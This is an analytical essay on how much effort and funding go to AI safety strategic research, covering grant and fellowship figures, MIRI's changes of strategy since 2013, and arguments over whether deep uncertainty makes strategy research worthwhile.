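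If McAleese had counted those authors, strategic research would probably have a smaller share of the total, but this isn't certain because social scientists outside the safety organisations also write about AI. One commenter on his count described a "gigantic" literature on AI governance and policies to prevent extreme risks. Nobody has sorted that literature into strategic research, narrower policy work and everything else.

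### Money

Funding for technical work is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving says its giving for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports that a broader total, covering technical safety, security and field-building, rose from $168 million to $351 million over the same period. The organisation expects that total to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

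Neither figure lists strategic research separately, and the broader one doesn't mention governance. Coefficient Giving funds strategic work as part of governance. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited projects in "technical AI governance, policy, law, international coordination, and strategic analysis", with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. To work out the strategic share, an outsider would have to read each grant and decide how to classify it.

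The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers and funders, has estimates for the other large philanthropic funders. Many are best guesses from public information, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated interests within AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Broad |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Mainly advises large donors |
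| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Restrictions on AI, and examples of its good use |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | Open grant rounds |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic research |

Together these seven funders gave about $535 million in 2025 and may give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied three-quarters of the 2025 money, so its choices largely determine the split between strategy and technical work. Some of the 2026 figures are rough. For example, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates Longview's figure by doubling the growth in Longview's reported total during the first half of the year.

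The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is the sum of public grants in two of the organisation's funds. That is about $50 million more than the organisation's own total for technical safety, security and field-building. The two totals may cover different grants, so the difference may not be spending on governance and strategy.

Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, in what is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The Epoch AI grant, about $23 million a year, is the clearest sign of large sums going to something close to strategic research. However, it funds benchmarks, data and economic research, which are more useful as facts for other people's plans than as comparisons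 of those plans.

Groups that do strategic research in the narrow sense work with much smaller sums. The Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to raise a further $400,000 to reach its target budget for 2026. Resolution's grant is 400 times that shortfall. Small grants have also mattered for individuals and new projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each on average. EA Funds, which ran it, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million to start. The new fund will mainly support technical safety and governance, with forecasting as a supporting field.

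The bulletin doesn't cover what AI companies and governments spend on their own staff. For government institutes, the nearest substitute is McAleese's headcount. He splits the UK's AI Security Institute between technical work and governance, and lists the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (10 FTEs) under governance. Some of these people surely think about strategy, but he doesn't count them separately.

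### Places on training programmes

Fellowships affect who will be doing the research in a few years. MATS, one of the largest, pairs new researchers with mentors for about three months and publishes unusually detailed figures. Its *Summer 2026* describes that summer's round as its biggest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) breaks the applications down by research track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows add up to more than the 126 offers.

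| Track chosen | Applied | Reached the mentors' review | Received an offer | Offers as share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 | 2.2% |

Of the 126 people with offers, 17 (13%) had chosen the policy and strategy track. The number who spent the summer on strategy could be much lower, because some of those 17 may have gone to mentors in other tracks, and the track combined strategic research with policy work.

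Applicants who chose policy and strategy were more likely than empirical applicants to reach the mentors' review (45% against 38%), but those who reached it were about half as likely to get an offer. There may have been too few mentors for strategic work, or the applicants may not have suited the available mentors. It is hard to tell which, because someone who chose both tracks and won an empirical place counts as a success in both.

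For winter 2027, MATS has made strategy and forecasting a separate track. Fellows work in streams, each led by a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. *Find your fit in AI safety research*, published by MATS, lists 7 streams in strategy and forecasting, 12 in policy and governance, and 37 in empirical research. The strategy track includes about 11% of the 62 distinct streams across all tracks. Five of its seven streams are also listed in other tracks, and only the AI Futures Project and Civilizational Alignment are listed solely under strategy. Streams take different numbers of fellows, so these figures don't show how many places each track has.

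Other programmes concentrate on governance. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses a dataset of more than 600 alumni, in which the governance fellowships at GovAI, ERA, IAPS and Talos are each about half the size of MATS. An estimate from spring 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships during the year, and that the number finishing the 15 to 20 governance and policy programmes will be in the middle hundreds. Many governance fellows learn to work in or with governments, and none of these figures separate them from fellows who study strategy.

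### What nobody has measured

No published count covers everyone who does strategic research. Job titles and employers are unreliable guides, so a full count would require a survey that asks people how they divide their time, using a fixed definition of strategic research. It would include a technical researcher who spends one day a week on forecasts and exclude an administrator at a strategy institute. It would also show whether the 30 FTEs in the narrow count are most of the strategic researchers or a small part of them.

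Nobody has added up the spending on strategy and technical work either. Even a complete list of grants would miss strategy work that funders, companies and governments do for themselves. Coefficient Giving, for example, has had a team since 2025 working out what it should do if AI transforms the world within a few years. The team's salaries would not appear in a list of grants, and its conclusions may never become public.

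There is no count of strategic reports, essays and posts to compare with the 2,328 conference papers. The people who classified those papers suggest extending the method to preprints and to posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites that host much of this discussion. That would help measure how much is published but not the effort behind it, because a two-paragraph comment and a year's research can both appear as one post.

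Better data may come soon from EA Funds, which has promised quarterly reports on its new fund, broken down by cause area, starting before the end of 2026. The 2025 headcount is going out of date. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and if its non-technical staff grew from 20 to 60 while everything else stayed the same, the 8% share would become 11%.

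## Why did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turn from strategy to mathematics, and later change course?

For most of its early history, MIRI did strategic research and built a community of people concerned about AI risk. In 2013 it made mathematics its research priority, and in 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical work. MIRI explained both changes publicly, and in 2013 Luke Muehlhauser defended the turn to mathematics at length against a well-informed critic.

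MIRI had changed course before. By its own account, it began in 2000 aiming to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on making AI safe instead.

### The plan of April 2013

In April 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and make the mathematics of Friendly AI its research priority. It doubted that more publicity would achieve much. Two university groups with more prestige than MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, were also taking up outreach.

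MIRI wrote that further strategic research would still be very valuable if it was good, and one of its researchers, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. But strategy would get only a minority of the research budget, for three reasons.

Good strategic research was hard to buy because very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to contribute. Others struggled to catch up because insiders had not clearly written up most of their analysis.

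MIRI also claimed a comparative advantage in Friendly AI theory, meaning that it gave up less than other groups would by working on it. MIRI believed Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of the theory, and its workshops had become a meeting place for people interested in it.

Finally, mathematics attracted academic attention more easily. Strategic research on AI risk was interdisciplinary and speculative, and it relied on assumptions that other researchers might not share, such as the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. But when MIRI posted a draft of one mathematical result, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

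The plan was cheap to try because a workshop for four to eight people cost about $5,000. MIRI preferred to run several before deciding whether to hire mathematicians. The first, in November 2012, had four participants and led to a new probabilistic logic. Tarski proved that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define which of its own sentences are true. The new logic partly avoids this limit by letting a system assign probabilities to its own sentences.

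Someone could accept all of MIRI's reasons and still think that the world had too little strategic research, because having few people able to do it is a kind of shortage. Comparative advantage helps decide which group should do a job, but is little help in deciding how many people should do it.

### Can people learn strategy by doing technical work?

Muehlhauser also came to rely on the argument that some strategic questions can only be answered by trying to build safe AI. The April plan had not included this argument. He put it to three outsiders on 27 October 2013, at a meeting that MIRI (2014) later announced on its blog. The outsiders were Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

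In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky argued for technical work on the grounds that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so MIRI should find people who could solve it and pay them. Muehlhauser had several reasons, one of which concerned AIs that would be worse than a "paperclipper", an AI that pursues some pointless goal and is indifferent to people. An AI that almost shared human values might keep people alive in terrible conditions. Muehlhauser wanted to know how close such designs were to a truly Friendly AI, and how much extra effort it would take to avoid them. He expected to learn this from trying to build the systems, not "from a philosopher's chair".

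In an online comment that year he listed more questions of this type. How much harder is it to build a Friendly AI than an equally capable AI of any kind? Can many people work on the problem in parallel, and how much of the work can they safely publish? Could someone add safety to an existing system, or would they have to design for it from the start?

Muehlhauser gave three analogies. A start-up's founders should do some analysis, but then they have to build the product, because building teaches them things that analysis can't. Philosophers who comment on a science often do worse than scientists in the field who can think philosophically. And people who considered nanotechnology from a distance worried most about "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume everything. Working through the physics suggested that grey goo was probably easier to avoid than some of nanotechnology's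 other dangers.

Muehlhauser also thought that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers, some of whom would later turn to strategy. His example was Paul Christiano, who had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and co-written a paper on quantum money before he was 20. Christiano first became interested because he enjoyed a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI. After more than 200 hours of conversation with Shulman, he was in Muehlhauser's opinion one of the most useful strategists in the field. If this were typical, focusing on technical research might eventually advance strategy more than focusing on strategy directly.

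The visitors' objections exposed a weak point, since people can learn about the future from technical work only if it concerns the kind of AI that others will build. Muehlhauser himself thought the easiest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms, very unlike a system designed for safety from the beginning. Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the start, and suspected that mathematicians were not the best people for the work. Amodei didn't see why an AI would be dangerous just because it contained perceptual modules that nobody could fully understand. Yudkowsky said he could accept such modules inside a Friendly AI, but was much more pessimistic about adding a Friendly design to an existing powerful system. MIRI's preference for mathematics therefore depended on a strategic judgement about what kind of system would need to be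 made safe.

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser talked again in January 2014, and MIRI (2014) published a summary. Steinhardt didn't expect decision theory, one of MIRI's main topics, to be relevant to AI safety. He preferred to start from problems in existing systems and work up to harder ones. He suggested, for example, turning intuitive safety requirements into formal specifications, and agreed that tools for interpreting what a system was doing would help. Muehlhauser thought that program synthesis, in which software writes code to meet a specification, might be more useful than decision theory, though he wasn't sure.

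Muehlhauser also reported a lesson from the workshops that undermined one of MIRI's reasons for choosing mathematics. In April the institute had valued problems that mathematicians could enjoy without caring about AI. By January he had found that people who treated the problems purely as mathematics could work all day on something very close to Friendly AI theory without contributing to it. By far the most novel progress came from people who asked how an AI would use the result. Technical research also needed people who understood the wider argument, so MIRI could not buy it as easily as it had hoped.

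### The exchange with Wei Dai

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, was the critic who pressed Muehlhauser hardest in writing. His *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012) examined a common defence of MIRI's plans. The defence was that even if building a Friendly AI looked infeasible or dangerous, it was too early to be sure, so someone should investigate seriously before giving up.

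Dai replied that even the investigation would be risky unless the team was exceptionally rational. Its members might overrate their abilities, refuse to abandon years of work, or become attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. If the team did decide to stop, some members might leave and use what they had learned to build their own AI. Other commenters suggested safeguards, such as appointing colleagues whose whole job was to find faults, as one team writing software for NASA had done.

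Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI and had arrived there in April 2011, joined the discussion in about September 2013. He asked whether the question mattered yet, as MIRI was years away from having such a team. Dai said it did, because each safeguard would at least double the resources required and slow a careful team down compared with careless ones. Dai therefore thought that work on Friendly AI might do more harm by bringing dangerous AI closer than good by making AI safer.

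Dai then asked why MIRI did so little to interest people in strategy. He wrote that there were obviously too few talented people working on it and that he saw no disadvantage in recruiting more, whereas people who came for Friendly AI theory might end up making AI more capable. He suggested that MIRI hold strategy workshops, or at least take part when others wrote about the subject. Muehlhauser objected that MIRI was already doing a lot. He had begun a long series on AI strategy and interviewed experts, MIRI had paid Shulman's salary for years, and most of its publications were about strategy.

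Muehlhauser admitted that the technical work had taught MIRI "very little so far" about strategy, because MIRI hadn't been doing it for long. Dai thought that getting strategic information this way took a lot of resources and could do harm. Muehlhauser answered that strategic research also took a lot of resources to produce new insights, because Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had found most of the easy ones over the previous 15 years. Bostrom's forthcoming book, for example, had taken years of work and might contain nothing new to insiders. Muehlhauser argued that mathematics at least had other benefits besides whatever it revealed about strategy.

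Dai offered himself as a counterexample. He found it fairly easy to write down strategic ideas, and readers liked them. He argued that either strategic insight was not so hard to produce or insiders had already thought of all his ideas, and if they had, he asked why none of this thinking was written down. Muehlhauser's impression was that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of Dai's ideas. He explained that there was a great deal to write up, other projects often seemed more valuable, and people were sometimes reluctant to publish half-finished reasoning under their own names.

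It seemed crazy to Dai that humanity might face advanced AI with only two or three people having thought deeply about how to make it go well. He argued that others couldn't build on insights that stayed in those people's heads, and that because outsiders couldn't check the insights, they weren't a good guide even for MIRI. He also argued that MIRI was wrong to tell newcomers they had to catch up with the insiders, since they only needed to catch up with what was public.

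Muehlhauser agreed that the ideas should be published, but said he had tried many times to make that happen. Paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster, and having someone interview them and write up the notes had mostly failed unless he did it himself. He also pointed out that this was expository research, whereas the April plan had described original strategic research as hard to buy. Dai noticed that the plan had also played down expository work. Muehlhauser conceded that the passage was badly worded and corrected it, since he had meant only the basic explanations that 20 or more people could write.

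Dai had the stronger argument on this point. Muehlhauser's claim that the easy insights had already been found was a reason not to fund more strategic research, but only a small circle could check it because the insights were unpublished. An outsider who rediscovered one would at least have exposed it to criticism. Another participant similarly argued that newcomers could do some good by publishing even a twentieth of what the insiders knew.

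Dai and Muehlhauser didn't settle in writing their disagreement about academic attention. Dai argued that the ease of getting it was a reason to prefer mathematics only if the attention did good, and about as much good as attention to strategy would. Muehlhauser replied that this came from a deeper disagreement, which they planned to discuss in person with Yudkowsky. The deeper disagreement was about what would happen if MIRI succeeded in making the field popular. Muehlhauser suspected that Dai was worried about MIRI becoming locked into its mission. Dai said he was more worried about everyone else. If MIRI drew many people into the subject and later concluded that the work was dangerous, he asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?"

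The exchange led to one small experiment. Muehlhauser thought strategists might publish more if they lowered their standards, since a rough sketch could be enough to start a useful debate. He promised to post quick thoughts on intelligence amplification, or making people smarter so they would be better able to build a Friendly AI. MIRI lists the resulting post, "Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI", among his writings of that year. Muehlhauser apparently wrote in a later comment that the experiment "seems to have failed", though another reader had found the post useful. A single post is a very small trial, and it did not test workshops, which Dai had also proposed.

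### MIRI's review of its strategic research

MIRI kept doing strategic research during 2013, and Muehlhauser reviewed the results at the end of the year. His counts combine strategic and expository work.

| Output | Number | Staff time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with experts | 16 | A few hours |
| Short analysis posts | 14 | 5–25 hours |
| In-depth analysis posts | 9 | 10–60 hours |
| Papers MIRI published itself | 4 | No estimate |
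| Papers aimed at journals | 4 | No estimate |
| Chapters in a peer-reviewed book | 4 | No estimate |

At those rates, all 23 analysis posts took between 160 and 890 hours, or 4 to 22 weeks of full-time work for one person. Staff also spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book, perhaps as much time as they spent on all nine in-depth posts. The book chapters date from 2011 and 2012 but came out in 2013.

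Muehlhauser had no quantitative measure of what this work achieved, so he judged it from his own impressions and a few conversations with people who followed it. He thought it had largely met its aims of explaining MIRI's views and getting to know other researchers, but had done less to change MIRI's own views. Interviews on the future of computer chips and on automated mathematics shifted those views only slightly. Two posts on how well people can plan decades ahead and how well policymakers would handle AGI were only small steps towards testing MIRI's assumptions.

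He concluded that strong evidence about the long-term future of AI usually took a lot of work to find. He guessed that it might take the equivalent of ten doctoral theses to shift the odds on one important question by 2:1. He still wanted more people to do the research because the stakes were so high.

Muehlhauser also found that expository research was usually worth more per hour than new strategic research, because MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had an unusually large backlog of ideas that they had worked out but never explained clearly. Explaining an existing idea takes less effort than developing a new one and then explaining it. This finding supports Dai's complaint about unpublished insights, but it would become less true as people cleared the backlog.

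For 2014, MIRI planned to conduct at least four interviews a month, up from fewer than three. It also planned to publish short descriptions of research projects for graduate students, because students, unlike professors, were already asking for them. MIRI had thus begun to look for ways to increase the supply of strategic researchers, as Dai had wanted, though it still didn't plan to do much original strategic research itself.

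### From mathematics to policy

The mathematical work that MIRI started in 2013 became known as agent foundations. From 2017 to 2020 the institute concentrated on new projects that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, supporting technical work on a smaller scale and debating with other researchers.

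MIRI decided to change its priorities in 2023 and announced the decision early the next year. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute said that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

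MIRI was pessimistic partly because it thought that researchers, including its own, had made little technical progress compared with what was needed, and that most of the field was avoiding the hardest problems. The pace of AI development added to its pessimism. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

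MIRI drew new hope from the public. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI still expected its policy efforts to fail, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

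One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that research remained the institute's comparative advantage in the medium and long term and that it should not move too far into public communication. MIRI had also cited comparative advantage in 2013 to justify working on mathematics. The staff member wanted MIRI to work on technical questions that regulators needed to answer, such as how to measure whether a system was safe, and thought that persuading AI companies and scientists would achieve more in the next few years than hoping for regulation.

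Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gave the new objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Policy, communications and technical governance research now ranked above technical alignment research. When Roko, an EA Forum user, asked later that year what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team said it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". There was also a new Technical Governance Team, and a few people worked on policy in Washington. These statements give an order of priority but not the number of people doing each kind of work.

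MIRI had enough money to make the change. At the end of 2024, it had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had before a fundraiser, and it cancelled its planned fundraiser (MIRI, 2024).

MIRI has partly returned to strategic research through its Technical Governance Team. The team published its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, in about May 2025, according to the EA Forum's page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Going by its subtitle, the agenda describes the "strategic landscape" and lists research questions. Muehlhauser had also planned, in 2014, to publish questions for other researchers.

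### Was the choice of 2013 a mistake?

Dai was only partly right. MIRI did lose hope in its technical programme, but it replaced that programme mainly with advocacy. That is a stronger reason to doubt its other decision of April 2013, to cut public outreach. In *MIRI strategy*, an online discussion from that year, one participant thought MIRI was more likely to improve the odds by persuading and educating people than by doing mathematics or trying to build a Friendly AI. Another agreed, adding that Yudkowsky's failure to convince many people in 2001 didn't mean he would fail in 2013.

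MIRI found a receptive audience after ChatGPT had shown millions of people what AI could do, and the same message might have been ignored ten years earlier. MIRI can't have known much about how the public would react, because most of its outreach until then had been to technical audiences. Yet one of its 2013 posts was an initial look at how well policymakers would handle AGI, and policymakers' reaction was among the main things that changed its plans ten years later. More work on that question might have prepared MIRI for the opportunity, or produced a confident answer that became wrong as soon as ChatGPT appeared.

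The idea that people learn strategy by doing technical work looks better now than it did in 2013. MIRI wanted to find out how hard it is to make AI safe. Years of trying convinced it that this is very hard, which helped change its strategy. But the programme may have failed only because MIRI chose the wrong approach or the wrong people, and Yudkowsky already believed the problem was hard when the work began. Other organisations haven't drawn the same conclusion. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its funding for technical safety in 2025. MIRI's other reason for changing strategy, the change in public opinion, did not come from its technical research.

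By 2024 both Soares and Yudkowsky thought that humanity should enhance human intelligence before trying to solve alignment, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. Muehlhauser had chosen a similar subject for his experiment with a quick post in 2013. The lack of useful debate at the time was therefore a poor guide to how much the strategic question would matter.

Dai's fear that Friendly AI research would speed up dangerous AI is harder to assess. The language models that alarmed MIRI in 2023 had no obvious basis in decision theory or in logics that describe themselves, so MIRI's mathematics probably did little direct harm. But Dai was at least as worried about the people MIRI would attract to the field. Testing that would require tracing what those people did later and estimating what they would have done otherwise.

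We also can't know what would have happened if MIRI had spent its 2013 budget on strategy. It might have trained a generation of strategists, or it might have paid for more studies that barely changed anyone's mind. Even Muehlhauser thought a nonprofit had only a slim chance of building a Friendly AI before others built AGI, and he valued the mathematical research mainly for other reasons.

The case for funding strategic research may have changed more than the difficulty of doing it. If a doctoral thesis takes five years, Muehlhauser's ten theses would take 50 person-years. In the earlier worked example, which used invented figures, a 2:1 study was worth at most a tenth of the budget. On those figures, the ten theses would be worth writing only if they guided a budget of at least 500 person-years. One reader of McAleese's count remembered about 30 people in the field in 2015, and they would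 have needed nearly 17 years to do that much work. The 1,109 full-time equivalents in the 2025 count would need less than six months.

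## Does deep uncertainty make strategic research the best next investment?

The main argument for more strategic research starts from ignorance. If nobody knows which actions would make advanced AI safer, finding out looks like a better use of the next dollar than acting on a guess. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People who want to reduce AI risk don't know which of their possible actions would help, which would achieve nothing and which would do harm.
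2. Acting without this knowledge wastes effort and sometimes makes things worse.
3. Research can supply a useful part of the knowledge at a reasonable cost.
4. Someone will act on the results while they still matter.

If all this is true, and the gain is larger than that from extra technical work, the next unit of effort should go to strategic research. The argument's best-known supporters wrote mostly about how uncertain everyone is. Their critics mostly doubt that research can reduce the uncertainty, or that anyone would act on the results.

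### Not knowing whether an action helps or harms

Nick Bostrom argued briefly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that strategic analysis has an especially high expected value when people are perplexed, because it helps them direct everything they do afterwards. For many key parameters in AI, he wrote, "we are radically uncertain even about their sign", meaning that we can't tell whether more of something would be good or bad. Rozendal and colleagues quote the passage at the start of their own case for strategy.

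By 2020, Luke Muehlhauser had left MIRI and was leading AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy. His *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) gives two examples of changes that could help or harm. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might speed up economic growth and so make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources, or it might leave too little time to develop safeguards.

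Muehlhauser used invented figures to show what this "sign uncertainty" costs a funder. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. It produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If the chance of doing nothing is instead 40%, and there is a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each, even though the grant is still twice as likely to produce the benefit as to cause the harm.

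The same figures give the value of a study that would reveal in advance whether the grant would do harm, but not whether it would do nothing. The funder would cancel the grant a fifth of the time, so it would spend $800,000 on average and get an average of 40 units. If the funder's other grants produce a unit for every $50,000, those 40 units are worth $2 million, so the study is worth up to $1.2 million, more than the grant itself costs. If its other grants produce a unit for every $25,000, the study is worth at most $200,000. At $20,000 a unit, the study is worth nothing, because the funder would do just as well elsewhere even after learning that the grant was harmless.

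In the earlier example of two programmes, the worst a funder could do was pick the less effective one, and even a conclusive study was worth at most a third of the budget. Bostrom was therefore right that analysis can be unusually valuable when it is unclear whether an action would help or harm. But a funder who has another good option that is unlikely to do harm has less reason to pay for a study of a risky one.

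### Flynn's bottleneck

In 2017, Carrick Flynn described a more practical problem, which was that the field couldn't yet use the talented people he kept meeting. He had spent over a year recruiting for the Future of Humanity Institute and was managing its AI strategy programme. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, he blamed a lack of direction. Nobody knew whether policies such as national AI laboratories or strict company liability for accidents would make the long-term outcome better.

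Flynn wanted to wait before pushing for most policies, because mistakes would be hard to undo. It is difficult to pass a law that is the opposite of one you recently lobbied for, and easier to start an arms race than to stop it. Ordinary rules of thumb didn't seem reliable either, because he had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and antitrust law might be harmful, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might be beneficial.

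Flynn thought disentanglement research would end the wait. *How would you define disentanglement research* quotes Helen Toner's description of it as "structuring concrete agendas out of an amorphous blob of worries". Flynn's colleague Ben Garfinkel gave the example of working out the plausible paths of AI development and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve piece by piece, as industrial technology did, or jump suddenly past human ability. With a good list of scenarios, people could say which ones a given policy would help in. Flynn expected even a small advance of this kind to create work for dozens or hundreds of other people.

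Flynn's argument is more about a shortage of rare ability than of money. He had tried disentanglement research and failed. He didn't know what made people good at it, and the only sign of ability he trusted was having already done it well. He advised most readers, even very talented ones, to build their skills and work towards influential positions instead. If he was right, a brilliant strategist would be very valuable, but another ordinary research post might achieve little.

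Not all of Flynn's reviewers agreed that this work was so central. Flynn thought the disagreement was about how many well-defined questions were left and how much answering them would clarify.

Flynn's post is labelled "no longer endorsed", with no explanation. He had called it his best guess at the time and said he wouldn't be surprised if his views changed. Parts of it, such as the appeal for people to fill vacancies in 2017, would have gone out of date even if the main argument was sound. Nobody should cite Flynn as a current supporter of the argument, but the unexplained label isn't evidence of any particular flaw in it.

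### Convergence's S-curve

Rozendal and colleagues made the argument more general in 2019. They thought strategy research was most valuable when a community knew roughly what it wanted, was unlikely to change its mind about that, and didn't know how to get it. They judged that people working on existential risk were in this position. Those people still disagreed about how much of the risk came from each possible cause and how likely civilisation was to recover from a collapse, and different answers would lead to substantially different priorities.

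Their model applies to each level of research, from values through strategy to tactics. They proposed that the total value of the research done at a level follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

Two constraints limit research at each level in its early phase. The first is a lack of clarity at the level above. Someone who is unsure what to value will often choose strategic questions that turn out not to matter, and only research on values can fix that. The second is that the field has no structure, and its problems are vague and hard to separate. Strategists have to sort this out themselves, so they make slow progress at first.

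The middle phase begins as the constraints weaken. Answers from the level above rule out irrelevant questions, so a larger share of projects produce something useful. Each success also tends to raise several new questions. Rozendal and colleagues expected this feedback loop to produce exponential growth.

In the late phase, researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information nobody has yet, or are lower-level. By then tactics research is past its own early phase, and the next project is worth more there than in strategic research.

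Rozendal and colleagues concluded from this that people should "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". They believed that this level was strategy in existential risk reduction. They didn't want everyone to move to strategy, because moral philosophers might do more good by staying in moral philosophy, and some tactical findings would be useful under many different strategies.

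They gave no figures, but a standard S-curve with invented numbers shows what the model implies. Suppose all the strategic research worth doing has a value of 100 units, and x researcher-years produce 100 / (1 + e^(−0.05(x − 100))) of those units.

| Researcher-years so far | Units of value so far | Units added by the next researcher-year (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 72 | 20 | 0.80 |
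| 100 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 128 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 144 | 90 | 0.45 |

If we also assume that a year of technical work always adds 0.8 units, the next year of strategic research adds more only while strategists have produced between 20 and 80 of the 100 units.

A field that has made 10 units of progress gains as much in the next year as one that has made 90. Slow progress in strategic research could therefore mean that the field is young and needs more investment, or that it is nearly finished and people should move on. Convergence concluded from the open questions that the field was young, but someone else could conclude that the same questions were open because nobody could answer them.

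Starting early is also risky, because a funder who began at 10 units would have to pay for about 32 researcher-years before the average gain matched that of technical work. If the money or time ran out sooner, technical work would have been the better choice. Rozendal and colleagues accepted that the case for acting on current best guesses is stronger the more likely human-level AI is to arrive soon.

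Nobody has measured any part of this curve. Rozendal and colleagues didn't say how to measure the value of strategic research, or test whether other fields had developed in this way. They judged how mature the field was from their own impression, supported by the similar opinions of Bostrom and Flynn. They also had an interest in the answer, because they were setting up an organisation to do strategy research. But they also warned that such research could uncover dangerous ideas or confuse the people it was meant to guide, and thought it very likely that some projects would waste resources. The S-curve is a clear way of stating their opinion about the field, but it adds no evidence for that opinion.

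### Have researchers already found the easy insights?

Max Daniel, commenting on the paper, thought the field was much nearer the end of the curve. He saw little room for useful strategy research that didn't draw on data or tactical knowledge, and thought effective altruists had mostly exhausted such research for existential risk. He believed many crucial considerations remained undiscovered, but doubted that this kind of research could reliably find them. He said he held his overall view weakly, and knew that people he respected disagreed.

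Daniel was more hopeful about gathering facts. He wanted better data on what goes into AI research and what comes out of it, a list of capability milestones for forecasters to use, and interviews with US officials about how well they understood AI. He thought he could come up with 10 to 100 such projects. He was also happy with work that directly helped a funder divide its money, but pessimistic about outsiders considering in the abstract how to divide resources among existential risks.

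David Kristoffersson, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that strategy research needed some data and tactics, but less than Daniel thought. He pointed out that the idea of existential risk reduction itself had come from what he would call research. He said more work of that type was needed, but it would have to differ in some important way, which he didn't specify, to produce anything new. Daniel replied that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years.

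They also disagreed about whether research was the right activity. Daniel expected the most useful work to look less like Newton developing his mechanics and more like executives debating their company's strategy in a meeting. Siebe Rozendal answered that such meetings depend on research by employees and consultants. Rozendal added that companies can check their strategies against their profits, whereas groups working on existential risk have no such feedback. The lack of feedback is a good reason not to rely on meetings, but it will also make it hard for researchers to learn whether a strategy was right.

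I find Daniel more convincing about research done from first principles. Muehlhauser made the same point about easy insights to Wei Dai in 2013. Funders also seem to have moved toward Daniel's view, judging by Coefficient Giving's large grant to Epoch AI for data and benchmarks. But this is a reason to change the kind of strategic research people do, not to reduce the amount.

### Learning from inside institutions

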